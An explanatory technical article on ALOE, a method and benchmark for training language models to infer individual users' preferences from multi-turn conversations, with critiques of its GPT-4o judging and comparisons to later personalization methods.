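# ALOE: Training Language Models to Infer and Adapt to Individual User Preferences

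## How ALOE trains a model to infer a user's preferences

ALOE is a method for training language models to work out what a user is like over the course of a conversation and to fit their replies to that person. Wu, Fung and colleagues introduced it in *Aligning LLMs with Individual Preferences via Interaction*, a preprint from October 2024, and presented the paper at COLING, a computational linguistics conference, in Abu Dhabi in January 2025. The name is a loose acronym of "ALign with custOmized prEferences" and refers to both the training method and a benchmark with 100 simulated users.

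Most chatbots learn how to respond through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices by scoring each response, and the chatbot learns to produce high-scoring responses. The score depends only on the prompt and the response, not on who is asking. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) gives an example where 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats. Pooled training gives directness the higher score, so everybody gets direct answers. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) point out that if one user prefers formal replies and another casual ones, the two styles score about the same and the reward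 reflects neither user's preference. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves more generally that the reward model ranks responses by their average chance of winning a comparison against the alternatives, which is the Borda count from voting theory. The paper calls the annotator's identity "hidden context" because it affects the choices but isn't given to the reward model.

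ALOE trains a model with two standard techniques. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of responses to the same message, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. A simulated user, which is a language model instructed to play a described person, takes the place of a human in the training conversations. In the benchmark, another language model, called an LLM judge, scores how well each response suits the person.

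Wu and colleagues illustrate the aim with a painter who lives in Los Angeles and has a 13-year-old daughter. The user wouldn't open a chat by listing these facts, but might mention an unfinished canvas in one message and a quarrel at home over homework in a later one. A good listener could infer from these remarks that the user is an artist and a parent, and reply accordingly. Even the full description doesn't include what this user would like to read, so the model has to learn both how to infer a persona from scattered remarks and how to write replies that suit it.

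### Building the personas

Each persona in the ALOE data combines a profile, which lists facts such as job, family and hobbies, with a personality, which lists traits. Wu and colleagues began with 20 seed profiles and prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate new ones in batches of 20, with seed examples in the prompt. They required each profile to include around 8 to 10 distinct facts that might come up in everyday conversation, without much detail about the person's work and with nothing about character. In a similar prompt for personalities, they requested 8 to 10 traits and excluded occupation and family.

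A language model that generates people by the batch will soon generate the same people again, so the pipeline needs a filter. An embedding model turns each profile into a vector, and cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way, with 1 for identical directions. Wu and colleagues dropped any new profile whose similarity to an existing one exceeded 0.6. That left 330 profiles, and the same process left 71 personalities. (The second number is probably so much smaller because there are many more jobs and hobbies in the world than ways of calling someone curious or shy.)

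Pairing every profile with every personality gives 330 × 71 = 23,430 combinations, from which Wu and colleagues drew 3,310 personas, about one in seven. The pool is less varied than the figure of 3,310 suggests, because each profile appears in ten personas on average and each personality in about 47. This repetition may help the model learn to infer preferences. If the same painter appears once as reserved and once as boisterous, the model cannot predict from the facts alone how a reply should sound and has to infer it from the way the user talks. Because profiles and personalities are paired this way, the role-play prompt includes an instruction to ignore the gender pronouns in the personality and use those in the profile.

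### One turn of conversation, four roles

Each conversation runs for up to ten turns, and language models fill four roles at every turn. The painter's second message illustrates all four. Suppose the first message was about a painting that was not going well.

The role-playing model receives the whole persona and generates the user's message. It is instructed to take the topic from the profile and the conversational style from the personality, to reveal only part of the profile in each round, and to talk as if to a friend, which means not always asking for advice. For example, the message might mention that the painter's daughter walked past the easel and laughed. The conversation would then have revealed that the user paints and has a daughter, but not her age or the city.

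Next, the induction model receives the conversation so far and the complete persona, and returns the parts of the persona that the user's messages have revealed. Here that would be the painting and the daughter. The prompt asks for "conservative judgments" and tells the model to extract only what is obvious, keep the original wording, and return "None" for the personality if no trait has been revealed yet. Selecting from a persona it has been given is far easier for the model than guessing a stranger's character, and it keeps wrong guesses out of the data to the extent that the model follows its instructions.

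The preferred model receives the painter's message and a hint containing the induction model's list. The hint also includes an instruction to infer, without showing any reasoning, which topics, conversational style and kind of response this user would probably like. A suitable reply might ask whether the laugh was for the painting or the painter, and suggest handing her a brush.

The rejected model answers the same message without the hint. It might write a decent paragraph on taking criticism well. The reply is labeled "rejected" only because this model wrote it, and it can be fluent, polite and correct. Its only guaranteed flaw is that it would work equally well for any user who sent that message.

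The pipeline then picks one of the two replies at random and adds it to the conversation, and the role-playing model responds to it. If the pipeline picks the paragraph on criticism, the painter's third message responds to that paragraph, and the other reply stays in the dataset as an unexplored branch. This is why Wu and colleagues describe the conversations as trees. Because the choice is random, the histories in the training data contain tailored and generic replies in every order, so the model learns to tailor its reply even after several generic ones.

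Each turn $i$ produces a record $\{m_i, s_i, p_i, r_i\}$, where $m_i$ is the user's message, $s_i$ is the randomly selected reply, $p_i$ is the preferred reply and $r_i$ is the rejected reply. The dataset has a little over 3,000 conversations of at most ten turns each, so it contains at most about 30,000 preference pairs.

### Why these pairs could teach inference

The preferred reply comes from a model that had a list of the user's traits in its prompt. The model in training receives only the conversation, without that list, and is trained to make the preferred reply likely.

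This is a form of context distillation. Snell and colleagues (2022) gave an early account of the idea in *Learning by Distilling Context*: a model generates outputs with extra material in its prompt, and then trains to produce the same outputs without that material. In the notation of Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, a teacher generates from $\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, c)$ and a student learns to match it from $\pi_S(\cdot \mid x)$, where $x$ is the task and $c$ is "privileged context" that only the teacher receives. For the painter, $x$ is the two-message conversation and $c$ is the note that this user paints and has a daughter. (In the strict version teacher and student are the same model. Wu and colleagues train four different models on their data, so the fit is loose.)

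Usually $c$ holds something the student can store in its weights, such as task instructions. Here the hint differs between conversations and grows within each one, so memorising the hint about the painter would not help the model with the next user. The mapping from the user's remarks to the hint, and from the hint to the reply, stays the same across thousands of conversations, so learning it is a plausible way for gradient descent to lower the loss on all of them at once.

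For this to work, the hint must list only facts the user has already revealed. If the preferred model received the whole persona at turn two, it might remark that thirteen is a difficult age. Nothing in the conversation would support that remark, so the student could only learn from it to state details about users without evidence. Because the induction model restricts the hint to revealed facts, a sufficiently attentive reader of the conversation could in principle work out everything that went into the preferred reply.

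The theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues offers another way to see this. ALOE still pools comparisons from thousands of simulated people and fits one set of weights for all of them. But the traits behind each comparison are now part of the input rather than the hidden context, because the conversation contains evidence of them. A model that conditions on that evidence no longer has to average over everyone. Lee and colleagues instead use reward factorization, which learns shared scoring functions for qualities such as formality, then estimates separate weights for each user from that user's past choices. ALOE stores nothing per user, so everything specific to the painter is in the conversation and is lost when a new one starts. This reliance on the conversation also makes the first message a weak spot, because the user has revealed very little, the context is still mostly hidden, and pooled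 training should still push the model towards one style for everybody.

Training a student model on a teacher's replies, which Hao and colleagues call off-policy, leads to exposure bias. The student practises only on text that the teacher generated, but in use it has to continue from its own earlier text, including its mistakes. The random draw between replies varies the histories but doesn't remove the problem, because they never contain the student's own replies. The alternative is to let the student generate and have the teacher correct it, which is related to the online reinforcement learning of later methods. Hao and colleagues compared the two approaches on mathematics problems and found that training on the student's own text worked better where the student already succeeded in more than 60% of its attempts. On problems that it failed in all 128 attempts, training on the teacher's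 text produced large gains and training on its own text almost none, apparently because the student never began a correct solution and so gave the teacher nothing useful to correct. These results may not carry over from mathematics to conversation, but if a model hardly ever tailors its replies to begin with, ready-made examples seem like the sensible way to start.

The model may instead learn a single style that appeals to most of these personas, without learning to infer preferences. The prompt for preferred replies asks the model to "always be concise", and Wu and colleagues print no corresponding prompt for the rejected ones. The pairs may therefore differ in length and chattiness as well as in their use of the persona, and a model could lower its loss a good deal by being brisk and friendly with everyone. A change in style should improve the first reply, whereas inference should produce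 gains that build over later turns.

### The two training stages

Training starts with SFT on the preferred replies. Write $h_i$ for everything the model receives at turn $i$, that is, the earlier messages, the replies that the random draw selected, and the current message $m_i$. The objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(h_i,\,p_i)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(p_i \mid h_i)\big]$$

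$\theta$ is the model's weights, $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $\pi_\theta(p_i \mid h_i)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the preferred reply $p_i$ given the conversation $h_i$, which doesn't include the hint. That probability is a product over the words (strictly, tokens) of the reply, so minimising the loss means making each successive word of this tailored reply more likely.

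Wu and colleagues mix a second dataset into this stage: CodeActInstruct, from *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). It contains about 7,000 multi-turn records of a model using code to act on an environment, selected to favour cases where the model improves from one turn to the next, for example by debugging its own program after an error message. The records don't concern users' preferences. The case for including them is that a model uses earlier turns to improve later ones both when it revises its code after an error and when it adjusts its tone to a user, and ordinary training data contain few examples of this. In a comparison using only Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the model's average fit score was 4.57 out of 5 when trained on the mixture and 4.37 when trained on the preferred replies alone.

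SFT makes no use of the rejected replies. DPO does, and its loss, in the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(h_i,\,p_i,\,r_i)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(p_i \mid h_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p_i \mid h_i)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(r_i \mid h_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_i \mid h_i)}\right)\right]$$

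The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The first fraction measures how much more likely the preferred reply has become since then, and the second does the same for the rejected reply. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the model ranks the pair correctly. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. At the start of training, both fractions equal 1, the bracket is $\log\sigma(0)$, and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the first fraction grows relative to the second, and Rafailov and colleagues show that each update gives the most weight to pairs the model currently ranks wrongly.

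Both replies in a pair answer the same message after the same history. Whatever they have in common, such as grammar or relevance to the daughter's laugh, largely cancels, and the training signal concentrates on what the hint changed. The order of the stages has a reason too. DPO works best on pairs that the reference model itself generated, and Rafailov and colleagues advise those who have only someone else's pairs to train on the preferred replies first, so that the reference model at least resembles their source. SFT on the ALOE data does exactly that. (Wu and colleagues call the DPO stage reinforcement learning, but the model generates no text during it. It only adjusts the probabilities of replies already in the dataset.)

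Two slips in the paper's notation could confuse anyone reimplementing the method. The printed DPO loss lacks the leading minus sign, so minimising it would make the model favour the rejected replies. The code used by Wu and colleagues presumably has the correct sign, since their models fit users better after DPO than after SFT alone. The paper also uses $s_i$ for both the selected reply in the record of a turn and the context on which the model conditions in the objectives, so the formulas above use $h_i$ for the context.

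Wu and colleagues trained with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and batches of 48 examples, for three passes over the data in SFT and one in DPO, with $\beta = 0.9$. The defaults of Rafailov and colleagues are a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, batches of 64 and $\beta = 0.1$, so the ALOE settings take larger steps but constrain the model to stay much closer to the reference model. For $\sigma$ to reach 0.9 on a pair, the odds of the preferred reply over the rejected one must rise, relative to the reference model, by a factor of $9^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ that is about 3.5 billion, which is less extreme than it seems because a reply's probability is a product over many words. At $\beta = 0.9$ it is about 11.5. Each pair's influence on training therefore fades after a modest shift in the odds, and the DPO stage amounts to a correction to what the model learned in SFT.

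## How the paper measured adaptation and what it found

The ALOE benchmark has 100 personas of the same kind as those in the training data, and people checked each one. GPT-4o plays the persona and talks with the model under test for ten turns. The model gives one reply per turn and the conversation continues from that reply, so the model has to build on its own earlier text, which it never did in training.

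GPT-4o also judges the replies, scoring each one from 1 (least tailored to the user) to 5 (most tailored). The judge's prompt contains the whole persona, the user's latest message and the model's reply, but no earlier turns. It lists three criteria: whether the conversational style suits the user's personality, whether the content or topic is relevant to the profile, and whether the reply is "human-like, engaging, and concise". GPT-4o returns a single number without an explanation.

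Since the judge has the whole persona, its score reflects how well a reply suits the painter from Los Angeles, regardless of how the model arrived at the reply. A first reply that mentioned local galleries could score well whether the model had inferred an interest in art, guessed, or mentioned galleries to everybody. The third criterion doesn't concern the particular user. It also overlaps with the training data, because the prompt for the preferred replies included an instruction to be concise too.

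### Alignment Level and Improvement Rate

Wu and colleagues average the scores at each turn over the 100 personas. If $q_j(k)$ is the judge's score for the reply to persona $j$ at turn $k$, the Alignment Level is

$$\text{AL}(k) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100} q_j(k)$$

The Improvement Rate (IR) is the slope of the least-squares line through the ten values of AL. With ten turns the mean of $k$ is 5.5 and the squared distances from it add up to 82.5, so

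$$\text{IR} = \frac{1}{82.5}\sum_{k=1}^{10}(k-5.5)\,\text{AL}(k)$$

Before any ALOE training, Qwen2-7B-Instruct's AL rises from 2.87 at turn 1 to 4.70 at turn 10. Its IR, the slope of the line fitted to the scores from all ten turns, is 0.254. If the score had risen by the same amount every turn, the slope would have been only 1.83/9, or 0.203, so most of the climb came in the middle of the conversation. The fitted line runs from 2.67 to 4.95, starting a little below the actual score and ending above it. Its $R^2$, the share of the variation between turns that the line accounts for, is 0.917.

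A model that starts near 5 can't have a steep slope, so Wu and colleagues add a normalized version, N-IR. They rescale a model's ten scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then fit the line again. This is equivalent to dividing IR by the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Any even rise gives an N-IR of 1/9, or 0.111, so a model that rises evenly from 4.0 to 4.1 gets the same N-IR as one that rises evenly from 1 to 5. Judging how much the replies improved therefore requires IR, because N-IR describes only the shape of the curve.

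### Scores before and after training

Wu and colleagues trained and tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each.

| Model | Average AL before | Average AL after | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 3.81 | 4.76 | 24.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.42 | 4.18 | 22.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 3.51 | 4.21 | 19.9% |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 2.89 | 4.65 | 60.9% |

The paper's headline figure of 32.0% is the mean of the last column. OLMo raises it considerably, as the other three models average 22.4%. Percentages are also awkward for a scale that starts at 1, because the same judgments on a 0-to-4 scale would have produced an average gain of about 47%. In points, the four models gained 1.04 on average, about a quarter of the scale's range.

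In the October 2024 preprint, the text doesn't match the table in a few places. The text gives untrained Qwen2 an average of 4.67, but the table has 3.81. It puts the other three untrained models below 3, which is true only of OLMo. It also puts the difference between training on preferred replies and training on rejected replies above 10.97% for all models, but the table's averages give 9.5% for Llama-3 and 9.7% for Mistral. (The 10.97% may be an average that the text presents as a minimum.) The 32.0% follows from the table, so these look like errors in the writing, and the numbers here come from the table.

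Wu and colleagues measured what the DPO stage adds by comparing the full ALOE method with SFT alone. DPO raised average AL from 3.69 to 4.65 for OLMo, from 3.85 to 4.21 for Mistral and from 4.57 to 4.76 for Qwen2, but barely changed it for Llama-3 (4.16 to 4.18). The mean relative gain is 10.0%, again pushed up by OLMo's gain of 26.0%.

In the ablation, training Qwen2 on the coding-agent records alone cut its average score from 3.81 to 3.40, with lower scores at both turn 1 (2.63) and turn 10 (4.27). Its slope also fell, from 0.254 to 0.228. Wu and colleagues still credit the records with improving interaction, because the slope was lower after training on the preferred replies (0.097) or the mixture (0.089). Adding the records to the preferred replies did raise scores, but by more at turn 1 (0.27 points) than at turn 10 (0.17). If the model had learned to use earlier turns better, the gain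 should have been larger at turn 10, so the records probably help for some other reason.

### How much of the gain is inference

Comparing scores across turns roughly tests whether training taught the models to infer preferences or just gave them a more likable style, which would raise scores from the first reply.

| Model | Gain in AL at turn 1 | Gain in AL at turn 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 1.18 | 0.28 |
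| Llama-3 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Mistral | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| OLMo | 1.68 | 2.06 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.02 |

On average, training improved the reply to the first message as much as the reply to the tenth. Qwen2 distorts this comparison because it scored 4.70 at turn 10 before training and had only 0.30 points left to gain. Without Qwen2, the mean gain was 0.94 points at turn 1 and 1.27 at turn 10, so about three quarters of the final gain was already present in the first reply.

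Some of that first-turn gain may come from adapting to the user, since even an opening message contains clues to the persona. If someone starts with three exclamation marks and a joke, a model that matches the tone has inferred something about how to answer them. But one message can't contain most of the 8 to 10 facts in the profile, so replies that draw on those facts should gain an advantage only later.

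Mistral comes closest to this pattern. Its slope was 0.011 before training and 0.095 after, and the trained model's score rose from 3.85 to 4.60 over the conversation. Treating the ten averages as independent gives standard errors of about 0.014 and 0.009 for the two slopes, so the untrained model's slope is indistinguishable from zero and the trained model's is clearly positive. The rise is probably not due to later messages being easier to answer well, because untrained Mistral and untrained OLMo talked with the same personas and showed little or no upward trend. Llama-3 fits the pattern least. Its slope after training was 0.018, or 0.16 points over the whole conversation. Training it only on the rejected replies produced a slightly steeper but much noisier slope.

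In a second test, training on only the rejected replies raised average AL for three of the four models. These replies were written without the hint, so they should teach no special attention to the user. Llama-3 rose from 3.42 to 3.80, half of its gain under the full method, and OLMo rose from 2.89 to 3.31, about a quarter of its gain. Qwen2 also improved, and Mistral stayed at 3.51. Some of the full method's improvement therefore comes from copying another model's way of chatting.

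A cleaner comparison is between models trained on the preferred replies and models trained on the rejected ones, turn by turn. Both sets of replies answer the same messages, so the difference between the resulting models comes from the hint about the persona and the request to be concise. For Mistral, the advantage of training on preferred replies averages 0.26 points over the first five turns and 0.42 over the last five. For OLMo it grows from 0.29 to 0.47, and for Llama-3 it falls from 0.38 to 0.34. Scores for single turns are noisy (OLMo trained on rejected replies jumps from 3.11 at turn 8 to 3.97 at turn 9), but each of these averages pools 500 scores. They suggest that Mistral and OLMo learned to use information that accumulates during a conversation, and that this adds about 0.2 points in the second half, less than the advantage already present in the first.

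The DPO results split the same way. DPO raised Mistral's score by 0.21 points at turn 1 and 0.52 at turn 10, as one would expect if the preference pairs teach the model to infer user preferences. OLMo gained the most from DPO of the four models, but its gain was nearly the same at turn 1 (0.72) and turn 10 (0.73).

Wu and colleagues don't report separate scores for the three criteria, which would have largely shown whether the gain was generic or came from inference. If training had mainly raised "human-like, engaging, and concise", the gain would be mostly generic, and if it had raised relevance to the profile at later turns, it would be mostly inference. *LikeBench* (2025), a later benchmark for how much users would like a model's replies, criticises ALOE for reporting a single composite score and for describing users with coarse keywords such as "extroverted". Wu and colleagues also don't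 report scores for the same replies against a persona with a different personality, which would have been another useful control. Switching personas should lower the score of a tailored reply much more than that of a reply that would please anyone.

### GPT-4o as author, user and judge

GPT-4o wrote the personas, the users' messages and the training replies, and it also scores the models. The preferred replies therefore reflect GPT-4o's idea of what a reserved painter with a daughter would like to read, and GPT-4o scores the trained model by the same idea. If that idea is wrong or relies on a stereotype, a model that learns the mistake scores higher. The test still measures some adaptation, because the model has to work out from the conversation which kind of user it is talking to. But a high AL shows that a model predicts what GPT-4o would consider suitable, not whether a real painter would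 agree.

A judge may also favor text in its own style. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage* by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two smaller models on the three sets of answers and had the three large models judge the copies against one another. Their leakage score compares two judges' win rates for a copy trained on one judge's answers. It is the percentage by which that judge's win rate for the copy exceeds the average of the two. If the average is 50%, a leakage score of 25% means that this judge gives the copy a win rate of 62.5% and the other judge gives it 37.5%.

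The leakage scores for the two smaller models were 23.6% and 27.9% when GPT-4o was paired with Gemini, but −0.1% and 1.7% when it was paired with Llama 3.3. So the bias can be large, but it depends on which judges are compared, and these experiments don't establish its size for ALOE. Li and colleagues also found more bias on subjective questions, and whether a reply suits someone's personality is a very subjective question.

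The ablation that trained on rejected replies gives some idea of how much a preference for GPT-4o's style could have affected the judge's scores, since GPT-4o wrote those replies too. If the judge simply rewarded its own style, training on them should have helped every model, but Mistral gained nothing. Such a preference should also raise scores on all ten turns about equally. It could explain part of the first-turn gains of Llama-3 and OLMo, but it doesn't explain Mistral's slope across turns well.

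Wu and colleagues checked the judge against people. Three annotators each rated 50 replies on the same scale, five from each of the ten turns, and the authors compared every annotator's ratings with GPT-4o's using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies on which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each score. The mean kappa was 0.789. If chance agreement were 40%, the raters would have given the same score to about 87% of the replies. This is high for a five-point scale, so the scores are unlikely to be peculiar to GPT-4o.

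Still, the annotators did the same job as the judge. They rated replies written for somebody else, and that somebody was a description. Kappa measures whether outsiders agree about what such a person would probably like. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) compared both kinds of outsider with the people concerned. Language models that judged preferences from a persona showed low and inconsistent agreement with the preferences of the actual people, and human third parties did about equally well. Two outsiders can thus agree with each other and both be wrong about the user. (Agreement rose above 80% on two-way choices when the model could express uncertainty and only its confident judgments counted. The ALOE judge has to give a number every time.)

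### What real users might change

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison with real people. The study had 530 people from 52 countries, who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier, each talk with four models without knowing which was which. It then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant from that person's profile. The simulated participants ranked the models in roughly the same overall order as the real ones. But on individual judgments, they agreed with the people they were simulating far less than people agree with themselves. They also talked about different topics than the real participants did, and resembled one another much more.

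Simulation tends to get coarse differences right, such as the average gain of about one point over 100 personas on the ALOE benchmark, so real users would probably prefer the trained models too. But simulated users are bad at judging whether a particular reply suits a particular person, and ALOE is supposed to measure how well a model adapts its replies to individuals.

The experiment also offers evidence on how much personal information helps. It compared four models. One was a plain Llama model and one had a description of the user in its prompt. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned the other two on the earlier ratings, one with a learned representation of each user and one on everyone's ratings pooled together. Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, but the personalized one was only marginally better than the pooled one. This resembles the pattern in the ALOE scores,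 which show a large constant gain and a small growing gain. The model with a description in its prompt is similar to the one that wrote ALOE's preferred replies, so its poor results are a reason to doubt that real users would have chosen those replies. The comparison is loose, because the model in the experiment was a Llama model and the descriptions were of a different kind.

Simulated users may also make inference too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real participants on τ-bench, a test in which a model handles customer-service tasks. The simulated users were excessively cooperative and uniform in style, showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, and gave more positive feedback than people did. Models also succeeded more often with them. ALOE's role-play prompt builds in similar cooperation by telling the simulated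 user to reveal part of the profile in each round. A real painter might spend ten messages on a broken dishwasher and never mention painting, which would leave few clues for a model that had learned to collect them.

Wu and colleagues limit each conversation to a single session of at most ten turns, in both training and testing. The results therefore don't cover users who come back the next day or whose tastes change over a long conversation. Adding turns to the current benchmark might not reveal much more. Trained OLMo levels off at about 4.85 out of 5 from turn 5, and trained Qwen2 stays at 4.98 after turn 7, so these two models' scores have little room to rise.

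## Later methods tested on the ALOE personas

ALOE trains a model on finished conversations and keeps no record of the user. Four later methods change one or both of these features and report scores on the ALOE personas. *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) introduced RLPA, which trains a model by reinforcement learning while it talks with a simulated user. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonalAgent, which keeps a written profile and asks the user a question when the profile doesn't cover a request. *Test-Time Policy Adaptation for Enhanced Multi-Turn Interactions with LLMs* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented ROSA, which changes the model's weights during the conversation. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang,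 Li and colleagues, 2026) presented CORE, which decides whether a new remark should change the stored profile.

Scores are comparable only within one paper, because the papers use different judges, scales and test sets.

| Method | Judge | What the judge returns | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOE method | GPT-4o | 1 to 5 | 100 personas |
| RLPA | GPT-4o | Pass or fail | 74 personas |
| PersonalAgent (replies) | GPT-4o | 0 to 100 | Random tenth of the data |
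| PersonalAgent (inferred profiles) | GPT-4.1 | Seven marks of 0, 0.5 or 1, averaged | Random tenth of the data |
| ROSA | GPT-5.6 | 1 to 5 | 100 personas |
| CORE | GPT-5.1 | 1 to 5, rescaled to 0 to 100 | 600 dialogues |

RLPA averages 73.38 in its original paper and 75.84 in the CORE paper, but this agreement is a coincidence, since the base models, judges and scales all differ. For example, if every reply earned 4 out of 5, the score would be 75 on CORE's scale but could be anywhere from 0 to 100 on RLPA's, depending on whether a 4 counts as a pass.

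The judges also have different information. The original ALOE judge has the whole persona, whereas the CORE judge has the conversation and only what the user has revealed so far, so it shouldn't reward a lucky guess. (Even the slopes are unreliable across papers. Zhang, Li and colleagues define N-IR as the slope of the score divided by 100, and report 0.098 for CORE. With an average of 82.94 over ten turns, that slope can't exceed about 0.085, so they probably used some other formula.)

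### Training against a user who answers back

RLPA starts from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. At every turn the model writes a reply and its current estimate of the user's profile, which has slots such as age, occupation and location. If $P$ is the set of true entries and $\hat P_t$ is the estimate at turn $t$, the first reward is the F1 score

$$R_t^{\text{profile}} = \frac{2\,|\hat P_t \cap P|}{|\hat P_t| + |P|}$$

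The reward combines precision, the share of the model's entries that are correct, with recall, the share of the true profile that the model has found. If the painter's profile has ten entries and the model lists four, three of them correct, the reward is 6/14, or 0.43.

This formula can reward guessing because it compares the estimate with the whole profile, including facts the user hasn't mentioned. Adding an entry raises the expected reward whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current score (21% in this example). A guess at the user's gender has a much higher chance than that. The ALOE method guards against this by restricting the hint to revealed facts. Some of RLPA's "true" entries are also guesses, because Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini fill any empty slot with a plausible value.

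For the second reward, GPT-4o-mini plays the user and decides whether to keep chatting after reading the reply. The reply scores 1 if it is all of natural, relevant to the user's interests, logical, engaging and informative, and 0 otherwise. The model trains on the sum of the two rewards with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update moves the model. Because the model generates its own side of every conversation, RLPA avoids the exposure bias of training on a teacher's text.

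The simulated user is also less forthcoming than the original one, so a model has to draw information out of it. It opens with "Hello", is cold at first, never raises a topic, complains about flattery, and reveals at most 15% of its profile in one message.

RLPA scored 73.38 under these conditions, against 44.32 for SFT and 45.27 for DPO on the same base model, which scored 7.97 untrained. But the prompt for RLPA's second reward is also the prompt for the test, so RLPA trained directly on the test's criteria and the other two didn't. Simply having the untrained model criticise and rewrite its own replies gave 52.43, more than either SFT or DPO. With the same self-criticism, GPT-4o scored 74.59, slightly above RLPA, although the paper's abstract has RLPA surpassing it. (The difference is nine replies out of 740.)

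The fixed greeting makes it easier to separate style from inference. "Hello" contains no information about the user, yet 62.16% of RLPA's first replies passed. Those passes must have come from a generally likable style or from guesses. The pass rate rose to 79.73% at turn 10, and inference may explain some of that increase.

Zhao and colleagues also trained the model with each reward alone. The average score was 45.54 with only the profile reward and 66.19 with only the response reward, so most of the improvement came from directly rewarding good replies. Adding the profile reward to the response reward raised scores by 7.6 points over the first five turns and 6.7 over the last five. The benefit didn't grow during the conversation, as it should have if the profile reward taught the model to use facts as they accumulate.

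### Keeping a written profile

PersonalAgent updates the user's profile using only the current profile and the user's latest message. During training, a judge compares each update with what the user has revealed, and gives full credit only if the update is complete, informative, consistent and free of invented facts. This is stricter than RLPA's profile reward because it penalizes even correct guesses about things the user hasn't revealed. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several attempts at the same conversation and reinforces the better ones.

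On ALOE, PersonalAgent reached 87.5% accuracy, compared with 78.4% for DPO and 70.8% for Qwen3-4B without further training. Accuracy here measures the quality of the inferred profile rather than the reply. Three of the seven criteria are consistency, safety and the absence of invented facts, so an empty profile could score 43% by meeting those three. The comparison with DPO favors PersonalAgent, which was trained to write profiles, while the DPO model was trained to write replies.

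The scores for individual replies are a better measure of adaptation. Training raised Qwen3-4B's score from 19.87 to 23.05 at turn 1 and from 36.78 to 83.53 at turn 10. Llama-3.2-3B gained 5.5 points at turn 1 and 49 at turn 10. Nearly all of the improvement came after the first reply, as expected if the models were inferring preferences from the conversation, whereas much of the gain in the original ALOE results was already present in the first reply.

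The test set weakens this evidence somewhat. Zhang, Wang and colleagues split the data at random, and each ALOE profile appears in about ten personas, so almost every profile in the test set must also appear in training with a different personality. The penalty for unrevealed facts discourages the model from reciting the rest of a profile from memory, but having trained on the profile could still make the clues easier to recognise.

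The same paper introduces ALOE-Unseen, a set of 3,820 conversations that each lead to a request the known profile doesn't contain enough information to answer. For example, a user might ask for a restaurant recommendation without having mentioned any allergies. A good response is to notice what is missing and ask about it. PersonalAgent scored 68.4% on these cases, compared with 54.2% for the strongest baseline, ReAct, a prompting method that alternates reasoning with actions. DPO scored 49.6% and the untrained model 34.7%. PersonalAgent had an advantage because it was fine-tuned on worked explanations from the same dataset, but asking for missing information is a useful skill that the original ALOE benchmark doesn't test separately.

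Profiles should help most when the relevant remark is far back in the conversation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this on PrefEval, a benchmark that wasn't built around the ALOE personas. In PrefEval, a user reveals a preference and later makes a request for which a standard answer would go against it. For example, a retired postal worker mentions disliking online courses and later asks for a course in data analytics. With about 3,000 tokens of unrelated conversation inserted, PersonalAgent identified the preferences with 78.8% accuracy, against 72.2% for DPO and 74.0% for ReAct, a smaller lead than it had on ALOE.

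RLPA's 70-turn test suggests that ten turns are too few to learn most of a persona. The model's profile score rose from 9.26 out of 100 at turn 1 to 52.54 at turn 50, then levelled off. By then it was close to the maximum that Zhao and colleagues calculated from what the user had revealed. They found that, with the original ALOE prompt, the simulated user did not reliably stay in character after ten turns, so longer tests need a better simulator.

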